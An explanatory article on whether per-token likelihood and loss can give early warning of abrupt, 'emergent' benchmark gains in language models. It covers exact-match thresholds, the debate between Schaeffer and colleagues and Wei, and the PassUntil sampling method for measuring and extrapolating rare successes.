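# Does Per-Token Likelihood Give Early Warning of Abrupt Benchmark Gains in Language Models?

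## What is an abrupt benchmark gain, and what is per-token likelihood?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and scores usually rise as models get bigger or train for longer. On some benchmarks the gain is abrupt. Several sizes of model in a row do no better than guessing, and then a somewhat larger one does much better. Per-token likelihood is a finer measurement, the probability that a model gives to each correct token. In several well-known cases, that probability was already improving while the benchmark score stayed flat. Whether anyone could have used that improvement to predict the jump is more contested.

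### Scoring one answer, token by token

A token is a word or part of a word. Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling.

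The same probabilities can score an answer that a person wrote in advance. Take another of the textbook's examples, the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, with "Charles Darwin" as the target, and treat each name as one token. The evaluator reads off the probability of "Charles" after the question, then puts "Charles" into the text (whether or not the model would have produced it) and reads off the probability of "Darwin". Each of these two numbers is a per-token likelihood. Their product is the probability of the whole answer, and the sum of their logarithms is its log-likelihood. Reversing the sign and averaging over the T tokens of the answer gives the cross-entropy loss, for which lower is better:

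loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(correct token | question and the correct tokens before it)

Here is the calculation for three imaginary models, with made-up probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Model | p("Charles") | p("Darwin") after "Charles" | p(whole answer) | Log-likelihood | Loss per token | Likeliest first token | Exact match, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 | −5.12 | 2.56 | "The" | 0 |
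| Medium | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.81 | 1.41 | "The" | 0 |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.40 | "Charles" | 1 |

Developers train models to minimise this same quantity on very large amounts of general text, where it is called pretraining loss. Pretraining loss is measured on different text from the loss on one task's answers, so the two need not rise or fall together.

### From probabilities to a benchmark score

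The last column of the table is exact match, which is 1 if the whole output equals the target and 0 otherwise. The small and medium models both get 0 because both would start with "The", even though the medium model gives the right answer ten times the probability that the small one does. Sampling many outputs would show the difference, since about one in 170 from the small model would be right, compared with one in 17 from the medium model. The pass rate is the probability that a single sampled output is right.

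A short test can easily miss a success rate of 0.6%. An evaluation's resolution is the smallest difference in success probability it can detect. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) sets this at one divided by the number of test items. With a hundred questions, the resolution is 1%, and a success rate much below that looks like zero.

Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold. A question scores 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model puts 0.30 on the correct option, 0.36 on one wrong option and 0.17 on each of two others. If 0.04 moves from the 0.36 option to the correct one, accuracy on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, summed over the options, so lower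 is better. It only improves from 0.68 to 0.60.

Those four probabilities add up to one because they are option shares, meaning each is one option's probability divided by the total for all the options. The raw probabilities can look quite different. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post from a company that hosts open models, gives the hypothetical example of a model that ranks the right letter above the other three, but whose most likely next token is "Zygote", which isn't an option. The model gets that question right if the scorer compares only the four letters, but wrong if the scorer reads what the model writes.

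Details like this can determine whether a model scores at chance. Hugging Face ran several models on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of nearly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, under three scoring methods. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model, got 25.6% when it had to write out the answer's letter, which is about what guessing would give, but 33.3% when the software compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. The larger LLaMA-65B fell from 63.7% to 48.8% with the same change. So a benchmark curve that is flat at chance under one scoring method may not be under another. Companies that sell access to closed models do not always expose token probabilities, and without them outsiders cannot compute a likelihood.

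### Emergent abilities

An ability that appears abruptly in larger models is usually called an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Researchers still use this definition most, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

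Read literally, the one-line definition would cover a lot of gradual improvement. CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the rest of the paper it comes from relies on both. Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that the jumps come largely from all-or-nothing scoring, labelled the two properties sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that the ability seems to go from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that seemingly nobody could have foreseen the scale at which this happens. The standard of comparison is a scaling law, a fitted formula (usually a power law) that relates loss or performance to model size, data or compute. Wei and colleagues note that cross-entropy loss follows such curves over more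 than seven orders of magnitude. On an emergent task, however, extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the large model's score.

Their first example is an arithmetic test that includes three-digit addition and subtraction. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute. The score then rose at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual calculations in training), in the version with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The score of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³ FLOPs and 68 billion parameters.

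For three-digit addition, Berti and colleagues quote GPT-3 accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The score first rises clearly above zero at 13 billion, but most of the gain came between 13 billion and 175 billion, over a nearly 14-fold increase in compute. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between those two sizes, so some of the apparent sharpness may come from that gap.

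The Word in Context benchmark, which tests whether a model can tell word senses apart, is a better illustration of unpredictability. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one worked example. Because scores had stayed flat as model size increased, GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But scale was enough. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, 540 billion parameters and about eight times the compute, scored above chance.

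The threshold for an ability can also differ between models. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters and LaMDA at 137 billion were near chance, although it used less training compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and architectural differences as possible reasons. A threshold measured in one model family may therefore be a poor guide to another.

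All of these jumps appear across models of increasing size, and each point on the curve is a separately trained model. The eight GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues list range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so compute rises with size.

Jumps also appear within a single training run, as a model of fixed size processes more text. Developers can track this by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Berti and colleagues describe such experiments on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On MMLU and some other benchmarks, scores stayed near random until pretraining loss fell below a certain value, and then rose.

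These two axes are worth keeping apart because checkpoints of one run share a seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data), while separate models may differ in seed as well as size. Smaller models can also give a warning before anyone pays for the large run, whereas a checkpoint can give one only after that run has started.

### Loss that falls while the score stays flat

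Interest in likelihood began with an observation from BIG-Bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, for which 450 researchers put together 204 tasks. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that performance on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others it stayed near zero and then jumped, which the researchers called "breakthrough" behaviour. Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, writes in the blog post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the BIG-Bench team also found smooth improvement across scales in the log-probability of the target answers.

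Wei and colleagues repeated the analysis on six BIG-Bench tasks they had classified as emergent for LaMDA. Three required the model to write an answer: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, and unscrambling words. The usual metrics for these are exact match and BLEU, which gives partial credit for word sequences the output shares with a reference text. The other three were classification tasks scored by accuracy. On all six, models trained with less than roughly 10²² FLOPs scored close to random.

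On all six tasks, the loss on the target answers fell over the range where the benchmark score was flat, so the small models were improving in a way that the score did not show. If the loss had also been flat, the small models would not have been getting any better at the task.

On the three writing tasks, the loss improved early but not at a steady rate. Its curve bends at about the scale where the score starts to rise sharply. In the blog post, Wei points to the phonetic transliteration task, where the bend is large enough to break the earlier trend and would have been hard to predict. On the classification tasks, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together at small scales and separated only around the scale where accuracy rose. One of those tasks, logical arguments, has just 32 examples, so a single question shifts accuracy by about three percentage points.

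Wei and colleagues wrote that their loss analysis does not explain why the scores jump or allow anyone to predict the scale at which they will. The analysis covered only six tasks, all ones where LaMDA's scores had already jumped. It included none of the dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks on which no model beat chance. If loss was also falling on those tasks, then falling loss is weak evidence that scores on any particular task are about to jump.

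### Hindsight, detection and forecasting

Advance warning matters for safety because developers need time to test for a dangerous ability and prepare safeguards. They have less time if the ability appears unexpectedly, and CSET gives the example of finding and exploiting critical software vulnerabilities. Even developers often find it hard to predict how their models will acquire new capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

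Whether likelihood can supply such notice depends on which of three claims is at issue, and arguments about emergence tend to slide between them:

- The curve looks smooth in hindsight. After a jump, somebody finds a measure that rises steadily through it. CSET notes that the partial-credit measures in the best-known critique of emergence came only after other researchers had discovered the jumps. With the answer in hand there are many measures to choose from.
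- Progress is detectable early. Some measure improves while the benchmark is still near chance, and a person who had only the small models could have seen it. The six-task analysis is evidence of this kind, subject to the worry about its sample.
- The jump is forecastable. Using only the small models, somebody states in advance how much compute the jump will take, and turns out to be roughly right.

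A smooth loss curve does not guarantee that researchers can forecast a benchmark gain. Wei's post outlines a method in which they would measure loss and accuracy on a set of small models, extrapolate the loss to a large model, and then convert the predicted loss into an exact-match score. The conversion is difficult because the small models all score near zero, which gives little information about where the rise begins. When Wei wrote the post, it was an open question whether this method could work.

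Lead time is the natural measure of how good a successful forecast is. It is the compute at which an ability appears divided by the compute of the largest model or latest checkpoint used in the forecast. If GPT-3's arithmetic appears at 13 billion parameters, a successful forecast from models of up to 1.3 billion parameters would have had a lead time of about 10. Including the 6.7-billion-parameter model would have reduced it to about 2. Within a single training run, compute grows roughly in proportion to the tokens processed, so a lead time of 2 means the warning came about halfway to the point where the ability appears.

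The ratio also depends on the score at which an ability counts as having appeared. If three-digit addition counts as appearing only at the 175-billion-parameter model, where accuracy reached 80%, the same forecast has a lead time nearly 14 times as long. A lead time therefore means little unless the forecaster sets the threshold score beforehand.

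## Can smooth token probabilities produce an abrupt score?

Smooth token probabilities can produce an abrupt score under exact match, which requires every token of an answer to be right. The score therefore depends on the product of the token probabilities, which for a long answer stays near zero until each probability is close to one. Wei and colleagues warned in 2022 that exact match on long answers could make steady, compounding gains look like emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues turned the idea into a formula and tested predictions from it.

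### From a smooth loss to a jump

Take a family of models that differ in their number of parameters, N. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that the cross-entropy loss per token falls as a power law:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c and α are constants, and α is negative, so bigger models have lower loss. The argument doesn't need this exact form, only a smooth and predictable fall. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives the probability of getting one token right:

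p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

exact match ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L × loss(N))

On a ten-token answer, a model with a per-token probability of 0.5 scores about 0.001 on exact match, or one success in 1,024 attempts. At 0.9 the score is about 0.35, and at 0.99 it is about 0.90. Exact match alone would suggest that the first model can't do the task at all, although it gets half the tokens right.

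Token edit distance is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the output into the target. If the model makes only substitution errors, the expected distance is L × (1 − p), which is 5, 1 and 0.1 tokens for the same three models.

The table below shows a hypothetical family of models, again on a ten-token answer. Each tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value.

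| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability of one correct token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0000001 | 8.0 |
| 1 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 100 billion | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The usual explanation of this formula, that longer answers give sharper jumps, is true if the horizontal axis is the per-token probability. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives this explanation for chains of reasoning steps. If the axis is instead the log of model size and the loss follows an exact power law, a longer answer moves the curve to the right without changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as rescaling N. In the invented family, reaching any given score takes a model about 46 times as big for a ten-token answer as for a one-token answer, but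 both scores climb from 1% to 50% over the same 23-fold increase in size.

So length mostly determines where the rise happens, and its steepness depends on how fast the loss falls. If the loss only halved with each tenfold increase in size, the model would have to grow 540-fold for the score to climb from 1% to 50%, which few people would call abrupt. Brando Miranda, second author on Schaeffer and colleagues' paper, said in a 2024 interview that the formula gives a sharp rise even for a single token. That is right if the loss on the task falls fast enough.

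Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, since the model may only have to pick one token. Here the score rises abruptly because of the threshold for picking the right option, a case of what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls metric-induced emergence. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from near zero to near one over a short period.

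Thresholds alone don't explain an abrupt benchmark curve. A single question's score flips, but a benchmark averages over many questions. If they flip at different model sizes, the average climbs gradually. The curve is abrupt only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size, and a smooth rise in the underlying scores doesn't guarantee that.

### Arithmetic with four GPT-3 models

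The main experiment used GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, in the four sizes OpenAI then sold access to (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters). Schaeffer and colleagues had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size when the answer had four or five digits. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved fairly smoothly with size and declined roughly in proportion to the length of the answer, as the formula implies.

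Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether the small models that scored zero had no ability at the tasks or too little for the test to detect. In the worked example above, a model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions. Using more questions, or sampling each question many times, makes such low success rates easier to detect. They generated more test questions and found that every model in the family did better than chance on both tasks, even when scored by plain accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer.

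This is good evidence that the small models could do a little of the task. It is harder to tell whether the improvement is smooth, because there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next, a gap that almost any rising curve could pass through. Berti and colleagues also find that the edit-distance curves are irregular for several answer lengths, and point out that the paper gives no error bounds or statistical test for how well its formula fits the data.

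Berti and colleagues also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the larger test. The original accuracy curves had a linear axis, but the curves with more data had a logarithmic axis, which makes a steep rise look gentle. For answers of three to five digits, accuracy still rises from under 10% in the smaller models to nearly 100% in the largest. Berti and colleagues conclude that the abrupt gains have not "evaporated", the word Schaeffer and colleagues used.

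Accuracy should rise steeply under the formula, so a steep rise on a linear axis is no evidence against it. The log axis also shows that the small models' scores are above zero and already increasing, which matters a good deal for extrapolation. But "evaporate" was a poor word, because the jump is still there when the measure is how often the model gets the sum right.

### BIG-Bench and the vision models

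Outsiders couldn't query most of the other model families with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that a real emergent ability should appear under any reasonable metric. Their emergence score divides the gap between a family's best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Because a high score only suggests emergence, they also checked a list of abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. Those abilities appeared under 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice accuracy.

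Berti and colleagues think the emergence score is too strict. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although the last step looks like a jump. They say the paper required a score above 100, but the paper states no such cutoff. Either way, the hand-annotated list doesn't depend on the score.

The 92% figure is also hard to interpret without a base rate, the share of BIG-Bench tasks that use each metric. If most tasks use exact match or multiple-choice accuracy, most emergent abilities will appear under those two metrics whatever causes them. Several of the 39 metrics also measure things like gender bias, where nobody would expect an ability to emerge. But BIG-Bench often scores one task under several metrics, so the lack of jumps under the others is some evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

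They add a warning about chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, a few sudden-looking curves would probably turn up through noise alone. (Those counts multiply to nearly 90,000 combinations. The paper gives about a million, but the worry is the same.)

A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy had jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and note that one of them, on Swahili and English proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either. The Brier score also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options, so a smooth Brier curve doesn't by itself show that the likelihood of the right answer changes smoothly.

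The last set of experiments ran in the opposite direction. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no abrupt gains in vision models, so they tried to create some by changing only the score:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average squared error fell smoothly as the networks got bigger. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly, at least for particular choices of cutoff.
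- They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose with size. When a model scored only if it classified every character in a group correctly, the rise looked like an emergent ability.
- They got a similar result with an older type of image classifier and groups of handwritten digits.

Miranda called this an interventional experiment because the researchers changed one variable and the jump appeared. The experiment shows that all-or-nothing scoring is enough to produce an abrupt curve from gradual improvement in several kinds of network. We can't tell from it whether scoring caused any particular jump in a language model, because a change inside the model could produce the same curve.

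Schaeffer and colleagues softened their claim about metric choice before publication. In their May 2023 preprint, they wrote that it was "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they wrote that it was "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They said in both versions that nothing in the paper rules out emergent abilities in language models. In the published version, they added that some jumps might reflect a real break in the scaling law while others come from the metric. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal workings, that metric choice explains some reported cases but not others.

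### Token errors are not independent

The formula assumes that each token has the same probability of being correct, independent of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the errors aren't independent, and in an appendix that the error rate isn't constant. They introduce one step of the derivation as an approximation that "would make most mathematicians cry". They defend the formula by arguing that the resulting curves still resemble the published jumps.

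For a single question, independence doesn't matter, because each per-token likelihood already takes the earlier correct tokens into account. Averaging over questions, however, introduces an error. Suppose a test has two ten-token questions, and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on one and 0.5 on the other. Its expected scores are 90% and 0.1%, which average 45%, but putting the average loss into the formula gives 3%. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions will therefore start to rise earlier, and more gradually, than its average loss suggests.

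The formula assumes that the model samples its tokens. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives every correct token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.6 will always produce the right answer, because no other token can be more likely. Sampling would produce it only 0.6% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their arithmetic tests with both methods, but the formula applies only to the tests that used sampling.

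*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far errors in longer outputs depart from independence. It used repetitive tasks with one correct output, where independent errors would make accuracy decay exponentially with length. Earlier steps affected the error rate at later ones. The departure was modest, with an error accumulation factor between 1.003 and 1.10, where 1 would mean independence.

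*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the simple rule is too pessimistic about long outputs. Under that rule, a 1% error rate on every token would leave only 37% of hundred-token outputs correct. The paper argues that most of the risk of error is instead concentrated in a small number of key tokens, and that the rest are nearly certain given the context. The right exponent would then be closer to the number of key tokens than to the length of the answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the rule only as a baseline. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps, but dependence between steps can make the true figure much higher or lower.

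None of this removes the jump, since the product of many probabilities still rises steeply as each one improves. But it does make the formula a poor forecasting tool, because the length of the answer doesn't determine the exponent. The formula also magnifies errors in the forecast loss. If the predicted loss per token is too high by 0.1, the predicted score is too low by a factor of 2.7 on a ten-token answer and about 150 on a fifty-token answer.

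### Is partial credit the right measure?

Edit distance can give a good score to an arithmetic answer that is far from correct. Berti and colleagues use the example 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 is off by 7,000, but only one digit is wrong, so its edit distance is 1 if each digit is a token. They take this as a sign that the metric scores answers that look right better than answers that are close in value.

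Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, defended partial credit to Quanta Magazine as a way to test how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. The magazine noted that 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 is, but edit distance would score 978 as highly as 376. In the interview, Miranda compared partial credit to school exams, where a pupil who forgets to carry a one still gets some of the marks. But a teacher gives those marks for the working, and edit distance compares only the final digits.

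This matters less if edit distance is meant to forecast arithmetic ability rather than define it. But then improvements in edit distance have to be followed by gains in exact-match score, and they might not be. A model could learn to give answers of the right length with the right last digit, which would steadily reduce its edit distance, but never learn to carry. Its exact-match score would then stay near zero.

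In the 2023 reply, Wei also objects to giving partial credit for wrong answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but he argues that any rule for how much credit it deserves would be arbitrary. Researchers also optimise for whatever benchmarks measure, so he thinks benchmarks should measure what people want. A commenter in a LessWrong thread about Schaeffer and colleagues' paper made a similar point about dangerous abilities, observing that an AI that can design a complete pathogen might kill people even if one that can design only 90% of it would not.

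Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this. They list as a limitation that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds. They advise using continuous metrics for forecasting, and collecting a lot of test data if only an all-or-nothing metric will do. Wei says a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if it could predict the score that people care about. So they disagree less over partial credit than it seems, and most of their remaining disagreement is about prediction.

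Researchers also disagree about whether partial credit removes the jumps at all. Wei and colleagues had rescored three BIG-Bench writing tasks with every metric the benchmark offered, including BLEU and a similar measure called ROUGE, and the jumps remained. They added that exact match can't explain jumps on classification tasks, or why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than random.

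Schaeffer and colleagues reply in their appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. In their simulations, a ROUGE score dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU multiplies together its scores for matching runs of one to four words, so a three-word output identical to its reference can score zero because it contains no run of four. The reply is fair for those two metrics, and it shows that partial credit doesn't make a metric smooth. It is less convincing when researchers score the probabilities directly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches during training even in the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers.

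### Choosing the metric after the fact

Any curve that only rises can be turned into a straight line by stretching the vertical axis by the right amount at each point, and that amount is easy to work out once the whole curve is known. This worried several commenters in the LessWrong thread on Schaeffer and colleagues. One argued that emergence is interesting because it happens on natural metrics such as accuracy, which people chose before they knew how scores would change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues' replacement metrics differed by type of task, and the commenter saw them as a way to explain away jumps that had already happened.

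Another commenter replied that edit distance and the Brier score aren't much less natural than accuracy, since someone who had never heard of emergence might still want to give partial credit. The commenter also predicted that both measures would continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks, and said that, if so, the charge of curve-fitting would be at least partly wrong. More than two years later, the sceptic asked what the new metrics had successfully predicted, but the thread contains no answer.

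Schaeffer and colleagues started their 2023 experiments from a formula for how accuracy and edit distance should each change with answer length, and their data roughly matched it for both metrics. So the charge that they searched through metrics until one gave a smooth line isn't entirely fair. But their predictions related one metric to another in models that already existed, and nobody used the small models to predict a larger model's score.

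GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition show what such a forecast might have looked like. If exact match is exp(−L × loss), then the negative log of accuracy should follow a power law in model size, whatever the value of L. The scores of 1% at 6.7 billion parameters and 8% at 13 billion give values of 4.6 and 2.5. Extending that trend to 175 billion parameters gives 0.24, or an accuracy of 79%, against an actual 80%. This is impressively close, but it was calculated in hindsight from three rounded numbers in a famous example. If the 1% was really 0.5% or 1.5%, the prediction becomes 87% or 71%. The method also needs a nonzero score to start from, so it could not have extrapolated from a model with an accuracy of exactly zero on the test.

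Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also depends on a scaling law, as a Stanford reading group noted in its 2026 slides on the paper. The group doubted that many of the abilities people care about are smooth functions of token probabilities. Wei mentions tasks on which scores fell over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula can't produce this pattern if loss falls steadily, because p^L rises whenever p does.

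Even when scoring causes a jump, the argument doesn't give forecasters a metric to extrapolate. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. She said the abilities are still unpredictable in that sense.

Barak's post on Windows on Theory suggests why this may be hard to fix. Many real tasks, especially reasoning tasks, require several steps to go right. If researchers knew the steps, they could track the probability of each and multiply them, but often they don't, particularly before any model has solved the task. They might then forecast a large model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

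## Can very rare successes be measured and extrapolated?

Forecasters can't extrapolate from small models that score exactly zero. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues got scores above zero by adding test questions. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the same questions and sampled far more answers to each one. Their method, PassUntil, can detect success rates of about one in 100,000. They used it to predict the score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model from smaller models alone.

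### Sampling until an answer passes

The idea came from a pilot experiment with four small open models on two BIG-Bench tasks. The models solved very little with a single answer per question, but they solved most of the questions at least once when given 10,000 random samples per question.

PassUntil measures rare successes by sampling answers to each question, checking each one as it is produced, until r have passed. If this takes K samples, the estimated pass rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after at most 10,000 samples on programming problems and 100,000 on the other tasks. The benchmark score is the average of the estimates over all the questions.

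The estimate r/K is the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the pass rate that makes the observed result most probable. If the true pass rate is P, the probability of needing exactly K samples to get r passes is:

C(K − 1, r − 1) × P^r × (1 − P)^(K − r)

The first factor counts the possible positions of the earlier passes and doesn't depend on P. Taking the logarithm of the rest and setting its derivative to zero gives r/P = (K − r)/(1 − P), so P = r/K.

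A maximum likelihood estimate can be inaccurate. When r is 1 and the true rate is small, the estimate has a 90% chance of falling between a third of the true rate and about 20 times it. It is also too high on average, because a lucky early pass produces a very large estimate. If a model passes a question once in a thousand attempts, the average value of 1/K is about 0.007, seven times the true rate. Averaging over many questions reduces the random error but not this bias. Setting r to 2 and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) as the estimate would remove the bias.

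The other problem is that the evaluator needs r/P samples on average, so measuring a pass rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would therefore require unlimited sampling. PassUntil reduces sampling on easy questions, where it stops after a few samples, but very little on hard ones. A question with a pass rate of one in 100,000 still has a 37% chance of going unsolved after 100,000 samples.

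In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) drew at least 16,384 answers to each question from every model they tested, continuing until they had 10 correct answers or 32,768 answers in total. For 128 school maths problems, they drew about 500 million answers across all their models, at a cost they put at more than $112,000. But their calculation uses 320,000 samples per question where the text gives 32,000. With the smaller number, the cost is about $11,000.

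### Lucky guesses and unwritten answers

PassUntil needs tasks that a model with no ability would almost never pass. Guessing on a four-option question gives a pass rate of 25%, and sampling noise around that rate hides a small model's progress. An evaluator would need about 750,000 samples to distinguish a pass rate of 25.1% from 25% with reasonable confidence. On an open-ended question that can't be passed by guessing, a model with a 0.1% pass rate needs about 1,000 samples on average to produce its first success.

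Lucky guesses happen on open-ended tasks too. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task, the model names a film from a row of emojis, and the grader accepts any output that contains the title. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of their 50 questions because the titles were common words, such as "It". Large and small models had similar pass rates on those questions. They also removed 3 of 50 questions from Date Understanding, another BIG-Bench task, because the model could copy the answer from the question. When pass rates are this low, a few flawed questions can account for most of the successes.

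An evaluator can compute the probability of a reference answer directly, without sampling, but this gives only a lower limit on the pass rate, and the limit can be very loose. A programming problem has many correct solutions besides the reference. If a reference program has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the whole program has a probability of 0.0014%. The model may pass far more often than that by writing other correct programs. Even a unique answer can be split into tokens in several ways. With GPT-4's tokeniser, for instance, the model can write "123" as one, two or three tokens.

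Another shortcut is to draw a modest number of answers per question and estimate how many questions the model would solve with more attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why this can fail even with unlimited questions. Suppose a model gets one attempt at each question and passes 1% of them. It might have a 1% chance on every question, or it might always solve one question in a hundred and never solve the others. With 100 attempts per question, it would solve 63% of the benchmark in the first case and only 1% in the second. In general, n attempts per question determine only n summary numbers about how pass rates vary between questions, so the forecaster has to make assumptions about the rest of the distribution.

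*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared such extrapolations with results from 10,000 samples per question. The usual methods' predictions were far from the measured results, and one method often predicted success rates above 100%. The paper recommends adjusting the number of samples for each question as results come in, an approach similar to PassUntil.

### The task scaling law

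Measuring a tiny pass rate is useful for forecasting only if it grows in a regular way. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for this growth from the scaling law for loss. They suppose that the loss on the i-th token of an answer depends on the number of parameters, N, as follows:

−log p_i = c_i × N^(−α_i) + L_i

Here c_i and α_i are positive constants, and L_i is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The derivation then needs several simplifications. One answer has to account for nearly all of the passes. L_i has to be zero, on the grounds that a strong enough model would be certain of the answer. And every token has to improve at the same rate, so that all the α_i equal a single α. Multiplying the token probabilities together then gives the task scaling law:

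pass rate ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α))

The constant c is the sum of all the c_i. Taking logarithms twice turns the curve into a straight line:

log(−log(pass rate)) = log c − α × log N

This is the exact-match formula with the length of the answer absorbed into c, so a forecaster can fit c to the data without knowing how many tokens matter. OpenAI used a law of this kind to forecast GPT-4's coding performance.

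Two questions from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems graded by running the code, show the law in use. These are the pass rates that Hu and colleagues measured:

| Model size (parameters) | 0.03B | 0.1B | 0.2B | 0.5B | 0.9B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier question | 0.4% | 5.1% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 56.8% | 79.7% |
| Harder question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.19% | 0.81% |

On the harder question, −log(pass rate) falls from 7.4 to 6.3 to 4.8 over the three largest models. Fitting the law to those three points gives a pass rate of about 1.6% for a model with 2.4 billion parameters. All the printed pass rates are multiples of 1/1,600, so they look like counts from a fixed number of samples. If so, the 0.06% pass rate of the smallest of the three models represents a single success. One more success for that model would have lowered the forecast to 1.3%.

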